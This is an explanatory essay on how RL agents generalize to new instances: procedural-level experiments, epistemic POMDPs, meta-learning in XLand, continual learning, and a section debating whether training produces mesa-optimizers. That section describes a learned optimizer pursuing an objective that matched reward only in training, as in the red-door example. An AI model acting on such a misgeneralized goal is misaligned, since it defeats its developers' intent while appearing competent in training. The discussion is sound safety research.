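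These are single training runs with models of up to three billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, was not trained on these puzzles in the study, but given eight attempts, it solved 84.4% of the Sokoban puzzles and all of the FrozenLake and Sudoku ones.

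## Does varied training prepare an agent for instances it has not seen?

Outsiders can seldom tell which tasks are new to a deployed agent, but researchers can if they generate the tasks. They write a program that produces as many game levels as they want, train an agent on some and test it on others. They can also vary the number of training levels while keeping everything else the same.

### How many levels close the gap?

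*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) tests agents on unseen levels of CoinRun, a simple platform game. A character starts at the far left of a level and must avoid fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. A program generates each level from a numeric seed. It picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number and size of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear. The same program generates the training and test levels, so the test levels are new samples from the training distribution.

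The team trained each agent for 256 million steps, on training sets that ranged from 100 levels to an unlimited number. The table gives selected scores for IMPALA, the better of the two networks that the team tried on every training set. The scores appear to be percentages of levels completed.

| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
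| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

An agent with an unlimited supply of levels met about 2 million different ones in training. Nearly every episode was a new instance, yet the agent completed about 98% of the levels with no built-in search procedure. In this game, a policy that only reacts to the screen could handle constant novelty.

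The number of levels needed depends on the network. With 4,000 levels, the simpler network still had a gap of about 12 points. The number also depends heavily on what the game demands. Cobbe and colleagues also generated square mazes up to 25 cells wide and let the agent see only the nine-by-nine patch around it, so it had to remember where it had been. The gap was about 15 points with 4,000 training mazes, and it took 64,000 to bring it below one point. The researchers suspected that the agent's type of memory might not suit the task.

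A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the method to the 16 games of Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much worse on unseen levels than on their training levels, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, scores on the training levels also eventually rose as the training set grew. In supervised learning, by contrast, larger training sets are usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the higher training scores to skills that the agent learns on easier levels and then uses on harder ones.

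The researchers also tested training without variety, in which agents played levels in a fixed order and went back to the first whenever they failed. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

### What has changed since 2019

Those results are now old, but the gap remains. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest recent results. After training on 200 levels per game, its agents scored about 0.9 on those levels and 0.674 on unseen ones, a gap of about 0.23 on a scale where 1 is the best possible score.

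Much of the improvement came from better visual processing. Trumpp and colleagues rendered Procgen screens at 112 pixels square instead of the usual 64, and used a network called Impoola, which averages each visual feature over the whole image before the policy uses it. The IMPALA network could not make good use of the extra pixels, and its best score was 0.527. The biggest gains came in games with small or distant objects, so some of the apparent failure to handle new levels came from not seeing their contents clearly. Neither network was part of a planning agent, so the scores don't show how well planning would work on the same games.

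An average over 16 games can hide a complete failure to generalize in one of them. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared trained policies on eight of the games with an agent that presses buttons at random. In Heist, a maze game with locks and keys, the trained policies averaged 2.88 on unseen levels and the random agent averaged 3.15, a difference well within the noise. Training three times as long raised the policies' score on the 200 training levels to 6.94, about twice the random agent's score on those levels, but did not improve their score on unseen levels.

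This is a preprint by one independent researcher with a small computing budget, and other methods do better on Heist. But the comparison with random play takes only minutes, and it shows something that a gap alone cannot.

### Why a new instance is harder for an agent than for a classifier

A classifier gets one attempt at each photograph, so its best answer is the most likely label, however unsure it is and whether the photograph is old or new. An agent usually gets several attempts and can observe the result of each, so what it should do depends on how unsure it is. On training instances, it may no longer be unsure of anything.

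*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) demonstrates this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses what it is. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses a point and guesses again at the same picture.

The best policy on the training pictures is to name the right label immediately, and ordinary reinforcement learning finds this policy. It will sometimes mislabel a new picture. The picture doesn't change after a wrong guess, so a policy that maps each picture to one label repeats the guess until the episode ends.

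Some made-up numbers show how much this costs. Suppose that, given everything the agent learned in training, a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1, and that the episode stops after ten guesses. A policy that always answers "shirt" loses nothing 60% of the time and ten points otherwise, which averages 4 points. A policy that works by elimination tries shirt, then coat, then dress, and its average loss is

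$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$$

A policy without memory can't eliminate labels it has already tried, so its best option is to guess at random. Ghosh and colleagues prove that it should choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of how likely that label is. Here those probabilities are about 47%, 33% and 19%, and the average loss is about 1.7 points even with no limit on guesses. That is more than three times the loss from elimination, but less than half the loss from always repeating the same guess.

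In an experiment on labelling pictures, the policy learned by a standard algorithm did worse on new pictures than a variant that guessed at random after a first mistake, and worse than one that worked by elimination. All three policies are perfect on the training pictures. Once the agent has memorised those labels, it never guesses wrong, so training doesn't reward it for knowing what to do after a wrong guess.

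The general version of the argument treats the agent's ignorance as part of the problem. Training provides some evidence $\mathcal{D}$, which is compatible with many possible environments $\mathcal{M}$, some more probable than others. From the agent's point of view, a test episode begins when somebody draws one of these environments and doesn't reveal which. Its expected return is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

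where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mathcal{M}$. A Markov decision process in which the agent can't observe the full state is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one an epistemic POMDP, because the missing information is knowledge that the agent lacks. In the earlier example of a simulated robot that can't tell how strong gravity is, the observation leaves the answer out. In the guessing game the picture contains the answer, and the agent just hasn't learned to read it.

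The best policy for new instances may even be one that is never best in training. In their example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read the maps in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. If it then misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would have worked better.

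The equation is exact only if the probabilities $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ are right, and nobody knows the right probabilities for kitchens. Ghosh and colleagues approximate them with a method called LEEP, which trains four policies on different overlapping selections of levels, discourages them from becoming too different, and combines them so that an action favoured by any one of them can still be chosen. On unseen levels, LEEP clearly beat the standard algorithm in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, the standard algorithm, unlike LEEP, ended up doing worse on new mazes than the untrained policy it had started from.

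Keshari's measurements may show the same problem in a real game. A trained policy gives each action a probability, and the program running it can either draw an action at random according to these probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained policies averaged 5.93 on unseen levels with random draws and 0.60 with the most probable action. Pressing buttons at random scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most probable action may repeat a failing route indefinitely, whereas with some randomness it would eventually get out. He did not test this directly, but he ruled out one alternative explanation, that the policy was splitting its preference between buttons with identical effects. Random draws do not always help, since in Fruitbot the most probable action did better in every run.

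### How a policy can learn to experiment

Ruling out answers that have failed works better than guessing at random, but an agent will learn to do it only if it makes mistakes during training. An agent trained on 50 pictures soon stops making them, whereas an endless supply of new instances keeps it unsure throughout training. Researchers can further encourage the agent to learn from its mistakes by letting it try each instance several times and rewarding it for all the attempts together. This is called meta-reinforcement learning because the agent learns how to learn.

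Suppose every training episode takes place in a different kitchen, where the tap turns either left or right with equal probability, and the robot gets six trials. The kitchen resets after each trial, but the robot keeps its memory. Any policy without a memory averages three successes. A policy that tries left first, and switches to right for the remaining trials if left fails, averages 5.5. Training raises the probability of behaviour that earns more reward over the whole episode, so it pushes the robot towards the second policy.

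In a new kitchen, the network's parameters stay fixed, and only the contents of its memory change. A recurrent network updates a set of numbers at every step and passes them on to the next. A transformer stores a record of earlier steps and, before each action, calculates which parts are relevant. Either network can store the result of an earlier attempt, such as the fact that left didn't work.

The robot can do this without predicting anything. It follows a learned heuristic, "repeat what worked, otherwise switch", which uses the recent past as well as the current view, and it finds out what happens by turning the tap. This gives an agent a way to deal with novelty without a ready-made answer or look-ahead, as long as mistakes do little harm. Turning a tap the wrong way wastes a second, but a robot can't learn by trial and error how hard it can squeeze the owner's only crystal vase.

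### Billions of made-up tasks

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a much larger test of varied training built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Each task combines a world, a game and any other players, who have their own policies. The world is a generated 3D landscape with movable objects. The game gives each player a goal built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. The agent sees the world from its character's viewpoint and receives a description of its own goal, but no signal of when it is earning reward.

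The agent trained on 700,000 games. Without practice, it did well at versions of Capture the Flag and hide and seek, which were among the games held out of training. It also earned some reward in every test task that a human could solve, but this is a weak test of skill because a player earns reward for every moment its goal is met, even by luck.

Stooke and colleagues noticed that when the agent didn't know how to reach a goal, it tended to try things until it recognised that it had succeeded. They describe its behaviour as generally applicable rather than the best for any one task. Training it on a new task for a further 100 million steps, which took about half an hour, often improved performance dramatically, while training from scratch on the same task often failed altogether.

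The successor, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023), focused on tasks that require experimentation. It added rules about what happens when objects meet. If a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, for example, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent may not be told some or all of the rules, so it has to discover them. There are more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The agent, AdA, trained on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion, a vanishingly small share of the total.

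During training, AdA had one to six trials at each task, and each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 tasks from the same generator that were not in the training pool. On over 80% of them, its score on the last trial rose when it had more trials. In one hand-designed task, combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end. AdA tried combinations in the first trial or two, and once it found one that worked, it repeated it faster. After eight trials, it did nearly as well as a copy that had trained on the test tasks.

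AdA and human players attempted the same 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA improved at least as quickly as the humans, particularly over the first few trials. Their scores are harder to compare than their rates of improvement, because the human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA and the humans each solved some tasks that the other couldn't.

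Architecture, task selection and the number of training tasks all affected how well agents adapted. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt, but one that could look back at stored moments achieved most of a transformer's performance. Concentrating on tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked much better than picking training tasks uniformly at random. Agents that trained on 25 billion tasks did better on unseen ones than agents of the same size that trained on 200 million, especially on tasks where scores were low.

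AdA is weaker evidence than the tap example that an agent can experiment without looking ahead, because in training it also learned to predict its rewards, the value of its situation and its own next actions up to four steps ahead. Bauer and colleagues describe no procedure that compares plans while it plays, and they call its behaviour "hypothesis-driven" based on watching what it did. But a large transformer that has learned to predict consequences could be doing something like planning internally, and these experiments were not designed to detect that.

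### Variety helps where the training varied

AdA's failures mostly come from gaps in its training. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, despite its $10^{40}$ tasks. AdA also stopped improving after about 13 trials when it had trained on at most six. A version trained on up to 24 trials, with a longer memory to match, kept improving for over half an hour.

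CoinRun scores also can't show whether an agent has learned to get the coin or to run right. The coin is at the far right in every level, so the two kinds of agent would behave almost identically. More levels from the same program would not distinguish them, however many were added, but one level with the coin somewhere else might.

A count of training instances is therefore of little use without a list of what varied among them. Korniak and colleagues found the same with simulated household robots when they varied the scenes but not the object. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model with 8 billion parameters practised on 20,000 programming problems, either all of one type or spread over four types. The model did better on mathematics problems, which were in neither training set, when it had practised on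 four types. So varied training can sometimes help with kinds of task it did not include, presumably because the tasks share some underlying skill. Nobody has a reliable way to predict when this will happen.

For a household robot, the practical difficulty is knowing what to vary. A developer can easily randomise wall colours and the positions of plates, but she will randomise the direction of the taps only if she thinks that taps might differ.

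### Should deployed agents keep learning?

If training can't anticipate everything that varies, another option is never to stop training. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed agents should do exactly that. They start from Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis and list four reasons why a frozen policy goes out of date:

- The agent's own actions change what it meets next, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes.
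- The environment changes by itself, through seasons, markets or worn-out joints.
- The people in charge change their minds about what they want.
- Situations turn up that training never included.

The claim applies only to what the paper calls measurable deployment, where the agent can't reach the best possible policy but still receives a trustworthy reward. This excludes programs that have nothing left to learn, such as one that has solved draughts, and agents that get no feedback.

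Their best example is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its reward comes from what users do with the suggestions. The company updates the model every one and a half to two hours, partly because its training method needs data from the current version. The system now shows 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them 28% more often. Lyft's algorithm for matching drivers with passengers also keeps learning from completed rides, and the company credits it with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

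These figures are impressive, but they don't isolate the benefit of continuing to learn, because some of the gain may come from learning from real users at all. Behdin and colleagues' argument needs a comparison with a policy that learned from the same feedback for a while and was then frozen. They report that kind of comparison only in a toy simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, where the frozen policy eventually fails and the one that keeps learning does not.

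Continual learning also makes testing harder. A company can examine a frozen policy for months before releasing it, but a policy that updates every two hours keeps changing after it has been examined. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they alternated between the old and new systems in live service to check the effects before using the new one everywhere. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy can also become unsafe as the world changes, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the agent misbehaves. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't establish which risk is greater. The stakes also vary by application, since a bad code suggestion wastes a second of a programmer's time, while a bad update to a fleet of robotaxis could put the same mistake in every car before anyone noticed.

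They also consider the objection that policies trained beforehand generalise well enough. They reply that such policies adapt faster at first but remain limited by what their training contained, which fits AdA's difficulty with tools. They accept that an agent like AdA, which learns through its memory, could in principle count as a continual learner. Whether a limited memory can support continual learning over months of work is an open question.

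Household robots are the hardest case because their reward is the least reliable. Coding assistants and ride-hailing platforms get a usable score from almost every interaction, and a factory robot can be surrounded by sensors that measure its performance. Behdin and colleagues concede that feedback in a home is sporadic at best, and a failing sensor could cause the robot to learn the wrong behavior. A household robot, which meets a new layout in every home it enters, may therefore have very little feedback to learn from once it arrives.

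## Why might novelty favour agents that search?

A household robot that gets little feedback after delivery depends on what it learned in training. This could be rules that happen to fit the new kitchen, or an ability to work out what to do once it is there. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that the more varied the task instances are, the greater the advantage of building that ability in training instead of adding rules.

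The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible actions, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how the system works rather than on its results, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in a bottle. The person who designed the cap did the searching. Training is an optimizer because it searches for network parameters that earn a high reward. If the trained network also searches, it is a mesa-optimizer.

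Safety researchers care about this because a mesa-optimizer may pursue an objective that matched the reward only in training. In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors and trained in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it may skilfully navigate to red objects that are not doors.

### Working it out in training or on the spot

The argument starts from the idea that reliable performance requires a minimum amount of selection among possible policies. Hubinger and colleagues measure selection in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten halvings, or 10 bits. Training can do all of this selection in advance, or the trained agent can do some of it at run time.

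Learning rules that work for any instance is harder than planning for the one at hand. If a chair or a sleeping dog might block any of ten places on a kitchen floor, there are 1,024 possible layouts, and a robot's learned rules have to produce a good route through every one. A robot that plans needs only a route through the current layout. It can also adjust to a new layout immediately, whereas training can correct a bad rule only after the robot has used it.

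Some tasks need no search. An agent can play noughts and crosses perfectly by following simple rules, so training does not favour anything more elaborate. At the other extreme, Hubinger and colleagues point to chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a search procedure that programmers had written. They attribute the value of search in these games to the huge number of possible positions. However, Hubinger believed that one of these programs, AlphaZero, still played chess at about International Master level without search.

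They also use evolution as an example. Evolution had to optimise across a wide range of conditions, which kept the behaviour it gave plants simple, while animals with nervous systems can work out their own responses. Hubinger warned on the podcast AXRP (2021) against relying too heavily on this comparison, since people are not machine learning models. He said he had no idea how often trained networks were mesa-optimizers, but guessed that most at the time were not. He thought OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, probably relied on many heuristics and not much search.

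Hubinger also pointed out that behaviour in training can't distinguish an agent that searches from one that follows rules and acts identically. Both earn the same reward, so only novelty during training can favour search through the reward. If a robot practises in one kitchen until it performs perfectly and then moves to a thousand others, the new kitchens don't favour search in this way, however unfamiliar they are.

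### A budget for rules and search

Hubinger and colleagues turn the argument into a small model. An environment consists of $N$ instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. The other terms are:

- $P$ is the total optimisation power that training applies, in bits, and is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the optimisation power that the trained agent applies by searching, in each instance it meets.
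- $f(x)$ is the part of $P$ that training must spend to produce an agent capable of $x$ bits of search.

The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning learned rules. No rule helps in more than one instance, so each instance gets only a share of $1/N$. The agent searches after it knows which instance it faces, so every instance gets the full $x$. The model assumes that training arrives at the amount of search that makes the total largest:

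$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad P - f(x) \geq 0$$

Giving every instance one more bit of tuning takes $N$ bits of training, so an extra bit of search is worth building if it takes fewer than $N$ bits.

The paper gives no numbers, so take $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$, which makes each further bit of search more expensive than the last. Setting the derivative to zero gives

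$$1 - \frac{20x}{N} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^* = \frac{N}{20}$$

With 100 instances, the agent does 5 bits of search in each, and tuning contributes another 97.5 bits. Search contributes more than tuning once there are more than about 365 instances. At about 632 instances, building the search ability takes the entire budget, and adding more instances leaves $x$ at about 31.6 bits.

The total falls steeply as $N$ grows, from about 1,000 bits per instance when $N$ is 10 to about 32 when $N$ is 632. Search beats tuning mainly because tuning has become almost worthless, and the agent still does far worse in each instance than it would in a less varied world.

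Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that $f(x)$ does not depend on $N$, because a search procedure works much the same way wherever the agent applies it. In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the blog version of this part of the paper, a reader called that plainly false, arguing that a useful search procedure has to contain knowledge of its domain or it will repeat work that training has already done. Hubinger agreed that $f(x)$ varies somewhat, but expected environments to differ more in how much optimisation they need. The reader strongly expected the opposite. The disagreement matters because if $f(x)$ rose in proportion to $N$, more instances would never increase the best amount of search.

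The value of $N$ is also unclear, as the paper acknowledges, because people can divide an environment into instances more or less finely. This is the problem of grain again, but the model gives some guidance because only instances that need completely different policies count towards $N$. A thousand kitchens that differ only in their crockery might therefore count as one.

### What if some learning carries over?

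The assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy is even harder to defend. Another reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gave the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that did well at many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. The CoinRun agents are another example. They completed nearly all unseen levels, which they could not have done if nothing learned on one level had helped on the next.

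The following extension is new here and does not come from Hubinger and colleagues. Suppose that 1% of the tuning helps in every instance, and the other 99% is split between instances as before. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\left(P - f(x)\right)\left(0.01 + \frac{0.99}{N}\right) + x$$

The table compares the two versions, using the same $P$ and $f(x)$. All amounts are in bits per instance.

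| Instances ($N$) | Search, nothing shared | Tuning, nothing shared | Search, 1% shared | Tuning, 1% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 999.8 | 0.5 | 1,089.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 197.7 |
| 365 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 3.9 | 125.2 |
| 632 | 31.6 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 113.5 |
| 10,000 | 31.6 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 98.5 |

As $N$ grows further, search levels off at 5 bits while tuning still contributes 97.5, so search never dominates. When 1% of tuning is shared, 100 bits of tuning give every instance about one more bit. A bit of search is therefore never worth more than 100 bits of tuning, and the agent ends up with the same mixture of search and tuning as in a world of only 100 completely distinct instances.

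With these numbers, search would eventually contribute more than tuning if less than about 0.27% of the tuning were shared. With 1% shared, it would still do so if search took less than about a thirteenth as much to build. So under constant novelty, either search or tuning can contribute more, depending on how much learning carries over and how much search takes to build.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real household robot, but 1% doesn't seem like a generous assumption. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did about as well in unfamiliar rooms as a model trained in them, so it must have learned most of what it needed there in other places.

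People still use the 2019 argument, sometimes in a stronger form. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, lists varied training environments among three pressures that make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems. It claims that encoding a policy directly would need "exponentially more parameters" than a compact search procedure. That would be true of a robot that stored a separate route for each of the 1,024 floor layouts, since each additional place for an obstacle doubles the number of routes, but a network that learns to go round whatever is in the way doesn't need to store them.

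### Experiments with more and more tasks

Raventós and colleagues did something close to raising $N$ with small transformers in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task has its own hidden weights, which turn a list of input numbers into an output. The network sees some examples from one task and has to predict the next output. Its parameters stay fixed while it does this, so it must work out the task from the examples.

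A network can do this by memorising its training tasks and averaging their predictions, giving more weight to the tasks that fit the examples better. It can also use a general method that works on new tasks, such as ridge regression, a standard formula for estimating weights from data. With few training tasks, the trained networks behaved more like the memorising solution. Once the number of tasks passed a threshold somewhat below 32,768, they moved towards ridge regression as training went on. With 32,768 tasks, they did as well as ridge regression on new tasks.

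This supports part of the 2019 argument, since training on more varied tasks produced a general procedure instead of knowledge about particular tasks. But a general procedure need not search. Ridge regression calculates its answer directly, without comparing alternatives. The memorising solution is arguably closer to search, because it tests stored candidates against the examples.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied why the change is so sharp. In their small transformer, the parts that memorised and the parts that generalised were largely independent, and the outcome depended on how quickly each part learned. The number of tasks at which the network switched followed from a scaling law for memorisation. In Hubinger and colleagues' model, by contrast, search and tuning share a budget, so each bit used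 for search is unavailable for tuning.

Researchers also disagree about whether the general solution lasts. Raventós and colleagues claimed that, above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to the general solution. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that networks above the threshold also kept getting closer to the memorising solution over 100,000 training steps. With 256 or 512 tasks, they seemed to approach it faster than the general one. Similarly, in the budget model, longer training means a larger $P$, and multiplying $P$ by 100 raises the number of instances at which search overtakes tuning from about 365 to about 3,650.

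Enough tasks might still make memorisation impossible. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from different Markov chains (rules that give the probability of each next symbol). With more than about 256 chains, the network could memorise only some of them. A straight-line extrapolation suggests that it would memorise none with more than about 5,000.

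### Can the agent predict what its actions will do?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that search generalises well only if the agent can accurately judge what its options are, what each would lead to, and how good those consequences would be. For a robot in a new kitchen, that means knowing which grasps are possible, what will happen when it turns the tap, and whether the owner minds if it moves the wine glasses.

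AlphaZero can search effectively partly because it has the rules of the game, which let it predict the result of any move exactly. Shah contrasts it with the programs that learned to play Dota 2 and StarCraft, another complex video game. Their developers did not use AlphaZero's approach, and the programs' skill came mostly from training.

The strongest objection to the argument that novelty favours search seems to be that an agent's predictions are most likely to be wrong in a new instance. At the reversed tap, a robot that compares turning left with turning right will choose wrongly if its world model still contains the old tap. The CartPole agent had this problem when its simulation left out the sideways force. Novelty makes stored rules less reliable, but it can also make the predictions that search depends on less reliable. Search keeps its advantage when the parts are familiar and only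 their arrangement is new, as with a chess position or a chair in an unusual place.

Shah also doubted that search is needed for high performance. He thought that a large enough bundle of learned heuristics, trained for long enough, could play chess well. Hubinger replied that in a sufficiently varied environment, heuristics alone do pretty well, adding some search does better, and more search does better still. Shah said he did not dispute that adding search could improve an agent, but he thought heuristics could reach any given level of performance without it. When another commenter proposed a game built on a cryptographic hash function as a counterexample, Shah limited his claim to "realistic" tasks, which he said he did not yet know how to define.

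The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Shah allows the network and its training to grow as much as necessary, while Hubinger and colleagues ask what training does with a fixed budget. In their model, tuning also gets more weight as the budget grows. The remaining dispute is whether developers will be able to train agents enough for heuristics to suffice in environments as varied as a home.

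Shah also had doubts about mesa-optimizers themselves, because he thought it plausible that training would produce agents with broad abilities that they could use in fairly new domains, but without a single objective separable from those abilities. He noted that people don't seem to have such an objective either.

### Is search worth the computation?

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument for search that doesn't depend on novelty. Training tends to favour simple policies, and a search procedure can be a short way to describe complicated behaviour. For example, a general method for finding a path takes less space to describe than a list of every turn in a long maze. Training with a strong enough preference for short descriptions could therefore produce an agent that can solve any maze, even if it had trained in only one.

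Ivan Vendrov's 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* disputes this. Human programmers prefer short programs because they take less time to write, and the shortest program is often a search. An extreme example is bogosort, a tiny program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order, which can take a very long time. Gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's parameters, instead optimises performance within limits on computation and memory that the developer has fixed. Searching uses computation that the network could have used for a better policy.

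For example, a robot that has to choose an action 50 times a second could run a large network once for each choice. With roughly the same computation, it could instead run a network a thirtieth of the size 30 times and compare 30 candidate actions. Comparing candidates is worthwhile only if it improves the robot's choices more than using the larger network would.

Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They expected a preference for short descriptions to favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to work against them. They also noted that gradient descent improves a network through many small changes and that a half-built search procedure may not help at all, so training might never reach a complete one, even if it would perform very well.

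Vendrov makes an exception for environments with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Search wastes little or no computation there because no shortcut exists, so the preference for simplicity could be enough to favour search. This matches the version of the budget model in which almost nothing carries over between instances. On both accounts, novelty favours search most when experience of many past instances helps the agent little with the next.

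In the discussion below the essay, a reader said that search seems central to what people can do. Vendrov answered that humans outdo other species mainly because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge and coordinate, rather than because individuals are especially good at searching. The reader thought culture and search could both matter.

### General-purpose search

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that Vendrov had too narrow an idea of search. Listing possible actions and evaluating each is "brute force search", which is very inefficient. He thinks the kind that matters for the argument about mesa-optimizers is general-purpose search, meaning any process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it.

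Someone planning a trip to the shops first finds a gap in her calendar, then picks a shop close to where she will be at that time, and fills in the details later. Starting with the tightest constraint eliminates most plans, so she doesn't have to compare thousands of complete ones.

Wentworth gives two reasons why training might produce this kind of search. The first is that some heuristics are useful for many different goals. For example, a planner in a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit, which is easy to calculate, as a rough guide to which way to go. The same method works for most other destinations, so the agent doesn't need new heuristics for every task.

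The other reason is that problems contain smaller problems of the same form. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can first find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same procedure with a different destination. An agent that can change the goal of its search can use one procedure for all these smaller problems. Wentworth argues that training favours such compact solutions because they fix fewer of a network's parameters. More settings of the remaining parameters then produce the same behaviour, which makes the solution easier to find by chance.

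Vendrov objected that Wentworth's definition of search is too broad because it seems to include Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving sets of linear equations that calculates the answer without considering alternatives. Wentworth replied that his definition excludes methods that work only on a small number of problems. His definition is still much broader than the usual picture of an agent comparing candidate actions, so the claim that novelty leads to search is easier to satisfy under it. Evidence for Wentworth's version of the claim, such as a robot that handles many goals in many homes, would not show that the robot compares alternatives before it acts.

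*Searching for Search*, a 2022 essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes how difficult it is to decide what counts as search. An image classifier reduces an enormous range of possible images to one label, but few people would call that search. People disagree about whether evolution counts. The essay also gives reasons why search might not develop easily in a transformer. Information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction, which limits how many consecutive steps it can take for each prediction. The layers also generally don't share parameters, so if a search procedure evaluated options at five stages, the network might have to learn the evaluation five times, making the procedure less compact.

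A language model that writes out its reasoning can avoid much of this limit, because it runs the text it has written back through the same parameters before producing the next word. A robot policy that must choose an action from a single pass through its network can't do that.

The difficulty of defining search also makes it hard to detect inside a trained network. *Searching for Search* suggests that a network might search through constraints, or through simplified versions of a problem, without ever representing a complete candidate plan. A researcher looking for a list of possible routes inside a maze-solving network could therefore find none, even though the network was searching.

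## Which tasks can a fixed policy solve in every new instance?

In the 2019 model, search becomes more valuable as the number of instances grows. But whether an agent has to search also depends on the structure of the task. One short rule can solve some tasks in more instances than anyone could count, while no known rule helps at all with others.

Generalised planning is the study of single policies that solve every instance of a domain. A domain is a family of problems with the same kinds of relation and action, such as moving blocks with a gripper. Its instances differ in the number of objects, their starting positions and the goal. Most of this work concerns classical planning, where the agent observes everything relevant and every action has one known result. These assumptions exclude much of what makes acting in a kitchen difficult, but they allow researchers to prove that a policy works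 in every instance, whereas an experiment can test only some of them.

### A rule for any arrangement of blocks

The standard example is the blocks world, in which a gripper lifts one block at a time and puts it on the table or on another block. Ten numbered blocks can be arranged in about 59 million ways, and 30 blocks in more than $10^{35}$, so almost every arrangement of 30 blocks will be new to any agent.

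Suppose the task is to clear a particular block, $x$, so that nothing rests on it. Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, give a policy that does this in every instance. It uses only two features of the scene: $H$, which is true when the gripper holds a block, and $n$, the number of blocks above $x$. The policy has two rules:

$$\{\neg H,\ n > 0\} \mapsto \{H,\ n\downarrow\} \qquad\qquad \{H\} \mapsto \{\neg H\}$$

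If the gripper is empty and there are blocks above $x$, the policy picks up the top one. If the gripper holds a block, the policy puts it anywhere except above $x$. Every pick-up lowers $n$, the number of blocks above $x$, by one, and no put-down raises it, so the policy eventually clears $x$. With five blocks above $x$, this takes five pick-ups and four put-downs, and no plan is shorter. The policy works even for arrangements nobody has built before, without looking ahead or comparing plans.

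Bonet and Geffner's Delivery domain is closer to clearing a table. An agent on a grid has to carry packages one at a time to a target cell. Four rules are enough for any number of packages on any size of grid: move towards the nearest undelivered package, pick it up, move towards the target, and put it down. A robot that could already recognise and grasp plates could use much the same rules to take them to a sink.

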